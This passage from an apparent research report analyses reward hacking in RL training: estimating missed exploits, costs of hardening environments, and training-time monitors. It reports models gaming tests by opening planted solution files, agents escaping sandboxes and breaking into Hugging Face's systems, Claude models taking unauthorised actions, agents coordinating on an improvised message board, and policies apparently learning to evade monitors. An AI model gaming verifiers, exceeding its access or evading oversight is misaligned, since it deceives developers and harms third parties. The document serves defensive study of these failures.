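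Long outputs make the difference much larger. Suppose an exploit needs a particular string of 300 tokens, and the untrained policy would pick each correct token half the time. The whole string has a probability of about one in 10⁹⁰, so no practical amount of sampling would find it. Training could still reach it if shorter or simpler versions also earned some reward, because rewarding each version would make the next more likely. The Gaia2 policy's strings gradually became more complex in this way. Ordinary sampling can't build on partial successes, because every attempt starts from the same model.

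The comparison is rough because the divergence also includes honest improvements, and developers often add a penalty that limits the divergence. The comparison also applies to sampling a policy under its normal instructions, but telling a model to cheat can change its behaviour more than thousands of extra samples would, as the network bypass suggests.

### Planting exploits

A developer can also estimate how many exploits a search missed. Every such estimate is less reliable if the searcher withholds effort, because its failure to find an exploit is then weak evidence that the environment has none.

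One method is to plant known exploits and count how many the searcher finds:

estimated real exploits = real exploits found × exploits planted ÷ planted exploits found

For example, if a searcher finds 15 of 20 planted exploits and 30 real ones, we can estimate that there are 40 real exploits, ten of them still undiscovered. If it finds 15 of the planted exploits but no real ones, it would probably miss a similar real exploit about a quarter of the time. If it finds none of the planted exploits, then finding no real ones is no evidence that the environment is safe.

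The method assumes that real exploits are as easy to find as planted ones. Real exploits may well be harder to find, because a developer can only plant exploits that somebody has already thought of.

Roth and colleagues have built the necessary tools. They added a simulated file system with planted exploits to text games, and software recorded each time an agent used one, so no judge had to interpret the agent's behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* does the same for 89 command-line tasks. It adds an `admin` folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and monitors every access to those files.

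Both studies measure how often models cheat without being asked to. With the ordinary task prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files on 34.5% of the *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 47.7%. When the prompt warned of a possible vulnerability and told the models to avoid it, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to 15.9%, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%.

These rates don't measure how well a searcher finds exploits, because a model may notice a planted file and not use it. To measure that, a developer would have to instruct the searcher to look for exploits and count how many it finds. EleutherAI's test of its fine-tuned models on unfamiliar exploit types came closer to this.

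A developer should also plant several kinds of exploit. Across the 12 models that Roth and colleagues tested, the average cheating rate was 34.8% for bugs in a game's code, 12.7% for hidden solutions and 3.8% for files that could change an opponent's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited bugs in 36% of runs but opened hidden solutions in only 1.8%. A searcher's results on hidden solutions may therefore be a poor guide to how well it finds bugs in code.

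### Comparing two searchers

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, then counting how many marked animals appear in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two exploit searches:

estimated total = number found by A × number found by B ÷ number found by both

A large overlap between the exploits that separate searches find suggests that few remain to be found. Estimating the number remaining from this overlap assumes that the searches are independent and that every exploit is equally easy to find. The tester also has to decide when two slightly different attacks count as the same exploit, but can avoid this by counting hackable tasks instead.

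Two of Zhong and colleagues' searches show how wrong such an estimate could be. They found 28 and 36 hackable tasks among the same 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. If 20 tasks appeared in both groups, the estimated total would be 50. Together, the searches would have found 44 of them, apparently leaving only six.

But hinted attacks earned the reward on all 77 tasks. The estimate would have been 77 only if the two searches had overlapped on about 13 tasks, as expected if they had picked tasks at random. The overlap was almost certainly larger, because Gemini took part in both searches and some tasks were much easier to exploit than others.

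Both problems make the estimate too low, so a developer should treat it as a minimum. Pairing very different searchers, such as a person and an agent that reads the verifier's code, would probably make the estimate more accurate. The hardening studies report attack success rates rather than this kind of estimate, although they already run several models on the same tasks.

### Counting what turned up only once

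Fuzzers can run for days without finding a fault, so software testers have the same difficulty deciding when to stop. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats testing like a survey of species, in which each new kind of program behaviour is a new species. If many species have appeared only once, more are probably still unseen. The Good–Turing estimate expresses this as a probability:

chance that the next input reveals something new = species seen exactly once ÷ inputs so far

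In the main example, a fuzzer tested software for reading image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 different paths through the program, 447 of them only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million. After 24 hours, it was less than one in a million.

No input had crashed the program. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the Good–Turing estimate also gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will crash it, because a first crash would count as a new species.

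A developer could apply this to exploits by sorting attempts by strategy, including failed ones. If eight strategies appeared only once in 200 attempts, the chance that the next attempt uses a new strategy is about 4%. For a search without any successes, the simple formula gives a tighter bound on the success rate, 1.5%. Counting strategies is more useful for checking whether the searcher is still trying new ones. If all 200 attempts used the same five strategies, the developer should change the searcher or the prompt before running another 200.

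A related formula, the Chao1 estimator, predicts the number of unseen species from those seen once and those seen twice:

unseen species ≈ (seen once)² ÷ (2 × seen twice)

In the image-software example, this gave an estimated total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. The fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of a week, so the 24-hour estimate was too low.

These estimates cover only what the same fuzzer could find, and they assume that it keeps sampling in the same way. In *STADS*, an extrapolation made after ten minutes predicted that tests would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15, but they covered 83.3% because the fuzzer adjusts its sampling as it makes discoveries. An agent that reads summaries of its failed attacks also changes how it samples, as does a policy in training.

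Zhong and colleagues' KernelBench loops give a crude discovery curve for reward hacking, which counts new exploits as the search goes on. The curve flattened early for blind hackers but not for hackers that could read the verifier and share repairs, so a flat curve may show only that the particular searcher can't find any more exploits.

### Extrapolating from rare behaviour

A model's chance of misbehaving can be estimated even for prompts on which it usually behaves well. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such estimates to predict the worst case in a much larger set of prompts. They measure how likely each prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, take the ten highest results and extend the trend. It usually follows this pattern:

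−ln(highest probability among n prompts) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

C and k are constants that come from the ten results. For exploits, each prompt would be a training task. Suppose the highest chance of an exploit is 0.01% among 100 tasks and 1% among 1,000. The left-hand side has then halved from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in tasks, the highest chance will be 10% among 10,000 tasks and 32% among 100,000.

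When 900 prompts were used to predict results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of misuse tests, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time. The experiments covered requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, but not reward hacking.

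The method needs some signs of the behaviour to extrapolate from, so it can't be used if repeated sampling produces no exploits on any task. A developer can avoid this problem by reading the model's probabilities directly, but only for exploits that someone has already thought of. For example, the developer could calculate how likely the policy is to write the line that replaces the clock, even if it has never done so.

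Jones and colleagues also assume that the larger set of prompts resembles the smaller one and that the model stays the same, but training changes the model. They suggest tracking the highest probability to monitor a model in use, and a developer could do the same across checkpoints during training. A rising probability could give warning of a known exploit before the policy earns any reward from it.

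## What does advance search cost, and when does it pay?

A search may need thousands of attempts to find a rare exploit, but the published hardening loops make far fewer. Zhong and colleagues allow at most 30 attacks per task, and Zeng and colleagues at most 45. The prices below therefore cover finding and repairing fairly common exploits, and ruling out rare ones would cost much more.

### Model calls and machine time

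Zeng and colleagues estimate that model calls for hardening cost an average of $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench. After hardening, Opus 5 no longer managed to exploit 201 tasks that it had exploited before. The calls cost $643 in total, or about $3.20 for each of those 201 tasks. The real cost was higher, because the estimates leave out preparatory work and unmetered calls for judging attacks and reviewing patches.

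At the SETA price, model calls for 7,000 environments, about as many as Xiaomi released, would cost roughly $12,000. A typical training set might cost more or less per task, because nearly all the tasks in this study were hackable. An environment without exploits may still be expensive to search, because the loop can't label a task robust until it has accepted a repair. If the hacker never succeeds, the loop normally runs all 15 rounds.

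The table compares cheaper versions of the loop on Terminal-Bench. The last column shows on how many of the 102 tasks Opus 5 still cheated at least once in three blind attempts.

| Version | Model calls per task | Tasks still exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sandbox only | not reported | 48 |
| One batch repair, with validation | $0.24 | 39 |
| Loop, hacker can't read the verifier | $0.54 | 46 |
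| Loop, list of graded files frozen | $1.00 | 38 |
| Full loop | $1.45 | 18 |

The loop with a blind hacker cost only $56 in total, but it was poor value because it left just two fewer exploitable tasks than the separate sandbox alone, at $28 each. The full loop left 30 fewer for $153, or about $5 each. Batch repair cost less per task closed, at about $3, but it left more than twice as many tasks open as the full loop. The full loop closed 21 more tasks than batch repair for a further $127, or about $6 each, which is still very little.

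Machine time matters more when the task needs a GPU. Zhong and colleagues ran their loop on 100 KernelBench tasks for about 24 hours, using slices of eight Nvidia H200 chips. *Steering RL Training*, a study of ways to prevent reward hacking during training, reports a cost of about $60 per 3.5-hour run on five H200s, or roughly $3.43 per chip-hour. At that rate, the KernelBench run would cost about $660, or $6.60 per task, which is more than the model calls cost in the October study. It could probably have cost less, since the team ran at most 16 tasks at a time on hardware with room for 56.

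Command-line tasks need much less. Zeng and colleagues gave each container one processor core and 2 GiB of memory.

Zhong and colleagues also report spending about $5,000 on model calls, but this covers every hardening run, comparison and final test in their study. A developer who only wanted to harden the tasks would not need most of those.

### People, delay and exploit records

Human review can easily cost more than the model calls. At $100 an hour, a ten-minute review of one environment costs about $17, ten times the price of the model calls on SETA. Epoch AI, a research organisation that interviewed people in the industry about training environments, reports that preventing reward hacking takes extensive iteration on environments and tasks. Its interviewees found it hard to produce more tasks without losing quality, mainly because of the work of coordinating task builders and checking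 their tasks.

Environments can be expensive. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, a website copy used to train agents often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One copy can support many tasks, so the price per task is lower. Still, $20,000 would pay for the model calls to harden about 12,000 tasks at the SETA rate.

Searching also takes time. Zhong and colleagues give attackers and solvers twice the task's normal time limit, and fixers ten times. If the normal limit is 15 minutes, ten full rounds could take up to 45 hours. Tasks can run in parallel, but those that share repairs must wait for the slowest. The delay matters little if the search runs while the developer prepares other parts of the training run, but it wastes money if expensive hardware sits idle until the search finishes.

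A search also produces a catalogue of working exploits. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that publishing one, along with an automated hacker, could make benchmarks easier to attack, but they consider the risk low because they used only public models. If a catalogue ends up in training data, it could also help later models learn to cheat, as synthetic documents did in the experiments at the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers should filter these catalogues out of training data.

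Models trained to find exploits need stricter handling than a list of exploits does. EleutherAI's small fine-tuned models pose less danger than Anthropic's Hacker-Opus, but a developer who trained a frontier model the same way would have to secure it and decide whether to keep it after the search.

### What it costs to find out late

The clearest example of a loss from late discovery is the three days of training that Anthropic discarded in February 2026. Two larger interruptions followed that summer, but missed exploits were at most part of the cause.

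In July, during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that training had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a software package used a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface to copy the original, and earned a high reward. OpenAI says the reinforced cheating may have contributed to the model's later behaviour.

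OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the time to harden its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI gives no figure for the cost but describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also paused because of early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities.

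Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. At the end of August, some still needed manual review and others still needed a new version of an automated monitor. Anthropic said it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

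These pauses show how much work a company may have to stop when it repairs its environments in the middle of training, but nobody can say that an earlier exploit search would have prevented the incidents behind them. OpenAI's agents escaped by combining unknown flaws in a package manager (a service for installing software) that many sandboxes could reach. A search that only tries to fool one task's verifier might never test that service. OpenAI also had no reasoning monitors running on the evaluations, and an internal team had noticed some of the unauthorised communication in May, but its warning didn't reach the people who later handled the incident. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, an outside partner had left internet access open by mistake.

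A simpler check, confirming that every task can be solved, might have helped in OpenAI's case. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable before they start. The honest attempts at the start of a hardening loop also provide a rough check of solvability.

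### A break-even rule

Searching is worthwhile if:

share of environments hackable × share of those closed × loss per open exploit > cost per environment

The cost of advance search must include the honest solutions that repaired verifiers reject. Zhong and colleagues found that 16% of tasks were hackable, and the October loop closed 68% of the tasks that Opus 5 could exploit. Multiplying the two suggests that search would close exploits in 10.9% of environments, so it is worthwhile only if the loss from each exploit left open is more than about nine times the cost per environment. These figures come from different samples and only illustrate the calculation. The 16% is probably too low and the 68% too high. If half the environments were hackable and the loop still closed 68% of them, the loss would only have to be about three times the cost.

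The easiest loss to price is wasted computing. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, from a company that builds training environments, estimates it as follows:

64 attempts × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $480 per task per training run

The token count extrapolates a trend one year ahead, and Mechanize has a commercial interest in persuading developers to pay for better tasks. If attempts were a tenth as long, the figure would be $48. The table shows how large the loss must be for either attempt length. It uses the SETA price for model calls and ten minutes of review at $100 an hour. It also assumes that repairs reject 5% of honest solutions in hackable environments and waste 5% of the computing spent on those environments.

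| Costs included | Loss needed if training costs $480 | Loss needed if training costs $48 |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls only | $15 | $15 |
| Model calls and lost honest solutions | $50 | $19 |
| The same, with human review of hackable environments | $75 | $43 |
| The same, with human review of every environment | $204 | $172 |

If an exploit wasted all the compute spent on its task, searching would pay in every case except the last one at $48. But a policy doesn't learn every exploit. If it learned one in four, the average loss would fall to $120 or $12. Searching would still pay at $120 unless people reviewed every environment, but it wouldn't pay at $12 even with no human review. Developers who train on cheap, short tasks may therefore do better to discard suspicious tasks or use simpler checks.

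Reusing environments strengthens the case for searching. Mechanize assumes that each task is used in five training runs, which raises the computing cost at stake per task from $480 to $2,400. Human review of every environment would then pay for itself even if the policy learned only one exploit in four. But the developer would have to repeat part of the search as models improved.

Sharing repairs between environments can add a hidden cost. In the example, a repair rejects honest solutions only in environments where the loop found an exploit. If every environment imported the same faulty repair, the average cost of lost honest solutions would rise from $3.84 to $24. The block on `load_inline` spread between KernelBench tasks in this way and did even more harm.

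The rule also assumes that closing more exploits reduces the loss in proportion. This is roughly true of wasted computing but not of rollbacks, because a single exploit can be enough to cause one. Suppose 160 of 1,000 environments are hackable and a search closes 68% of them, leaving 51. If the policy has a 5% chance of learning each exploit independently, the search lowers the chance that it learns at least one from almost 100% to 93%. If the chance per exploit is 0.5%, the overall risk falls from 55% to 23%. A partial search therefore does much more to prevent rollbacks when each remaining exploit is hard to learn. When exploits are easier to learn, developers also need a way to catch the policy using them.

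### Catching exploits during training

*Steering RL Training* compared several such methods by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems where it could replace the function that ran the tests with its own. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of attempts. In every run without a countermeasure, it found the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it cheated in 79% of test attempts.

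In some runs, a monitor flagged cheating attempts and the training algorithm penalised them. In others, the algorithm discarded the flagged attempts so the policy learned nothing from them. With a perfect monitor, penalties kept cheating at about 0%, and discarding kept it at 0.9%. In both cases, the policy ended up better at programming than one trained without the exploit. A perfect monitor can therefore protect training without impairing learning, but it needs a reliable way to recognise each exploit, which developers usually lack.

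Imperfect monitors gave mixed results over three runs each. Penalties based on a probe, a small classifier that takes the policy's internal activity as input, prevented cheating in all three runs, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. Penalties based on a monitor artificially weakened to 90% accuracy failed in one run, so accuracy alone didn't determine the outcome. A language model judge caught 85% to 95% of the cheating but was right only about half the time. Penalising the attempts it flagged still reduced cheating, but clearly worsened programming performance. Discarding those attempts failed in two of three runs.

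A penalty can be too small even when the monitor catches most cheating. Let R be the reward for passing the tests, P the penalty and r the share of cheating attempts the monitor catches. On average, cheating then earns:

R − r × P

The study set the penalty P equal to the reward R. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating attempts (r = 0.9), a cheating attempt still earns 0.1R on average, while an ordinary wrong answer earns nothing except a small formatting reward. To remove this advantage, P must be at least R ÷ r, or about 1.11R. A larger penalty also does more damage whenever the monitor flags an honest attempt.

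Discarding attempts removes the reward for cheating but does nothing to discourage related behaviour. Even with the perfect monitor, the policy increasingly replaced the test function while giving a correct answer. When a poor monitor discarded many attempts, the few cheating attempts it missed also had more influence on the next update.

Some policies seemed to learn to get past the monitor. In one run, the answers became much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. Monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points in runs where the policy ended up cheating, but there were too few runs to be sure why. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the conference version of the study, adds a medical environment that partly rewards flattery. Its best methods matched the performance of training without exploits and caused no significant increase in cheating,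 but the paper also warns about imperfect monitors and differences between runs.

Monitoring can cost far more than searching. OpenAI estimates that its new system uses about 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. Applied to Mechanize's $480, that would be $96 per task in every training run. However, OpenAI's monitors also look for data theft, unauthorised access and destructive behaviour, so a company may need them anyway. In *Steering RL Training*, runs with the probe used about 46% more GPU time, though a better implementation could reduce this.

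A monitor can catch exploits that advance search missed, including rare ones and those that develop only as the policy learns. It can also detect behavior outside the task, such as agents leaving messages for one another. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Permission to cheat and rewards for honesty

Another approach is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds text to the training prompt that permits or encourages cheating, then removes it before using the model. This is meant to make the model associate cheating with having permission, so that it is less likely to cheat without it. Adding the text takes almost no effort, and the developer doesn't need to know the exploits in advance.

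Inoculation prompting did not work reliably in *Steering RL Training*. After the researchers removed the prompt, some policies rarely cheated, while others cheated almost all the time. The most protective prompt described the exact exploit, so a developer would have needed to find the exploit before writing the prompt. That prompt also harmed programming performance the most. The researchers did not test whether inoculation stopped cheating from spreading into wider misconduct, but they note that earlier work at Anthropic found it effective for this.

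Inoculation can therefore limit the harm from exploits that a search misses, but it doesn't fix the reward, so the policy still spends training time on cheating instead of learning the task. The policy found the exploit in all but one of the inoculated runs, so a developer can at least inspect the attempts in such runs to find exploits that the search missed.

Developers can also reward the policy for reporting a faulty task. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Such reports could reveal exploits that only the current policy is skilled enough to find. Rewarding them could also give the policy a safe option when a task is impossible, which a search for ways to fool the verifier doesn't provide.

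The reward for reporting exploits needs careful design. Suppose a confirmed report earns 1.1 points and a pass earns 1. A policy that knows an exploit would earn more by reporting it than by using it only if the developer accepted more than 91% of true reports. But if the developer also accepted more than 4.5% of false reports, the policy would earn more by inventing a fault than by trying a task it solves honestly 5% of the time. It could then learn to exploit the check on reports as it would any other verifier.

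The developer could make false reports harder by requiring a demonstration. The policy could submit two nearly identical wrong answers, one with the exploit and one without, and receive the bonus only if the verifier accepts the first and rejects the second. A judge would still have to confirm that both answers are wrong, but that should be easier than finding the exploit. The developer could also mix in tasks with known exploits to see how often the policy reports them. No published experiment has shown how well a complete scheme of this kind works in training.

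### Why companies use several methods

Anthropic reviews its environments, trains for aligned behaviour, and now runs a real-time monitor in the higher-risk environments, with modifications to avoid teaching the model to evade the monitor. OpenAI combines monitoring with alignment training and tighter security. Both companies have had individual safeguards fail or leave gaps. For example, Anthropic's reviewers dismissed warnings that were correct.

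Advance search and monitoring during training also make each other more useful. An exploit that the monitor catches can serve as a hint for the next search, which can test it on every environment. Fixing common exploits before training leaves less cheating for the monitor to catch, so the policy has fewer chances to be rewarded for evading the monitor.

A developer with a limited budget could run cheap checks on every environment and reserve the full loop for those that will use the most computing. Human reviewers could start with verifiers that many tasks share, where a mistaken repair does the most harm.
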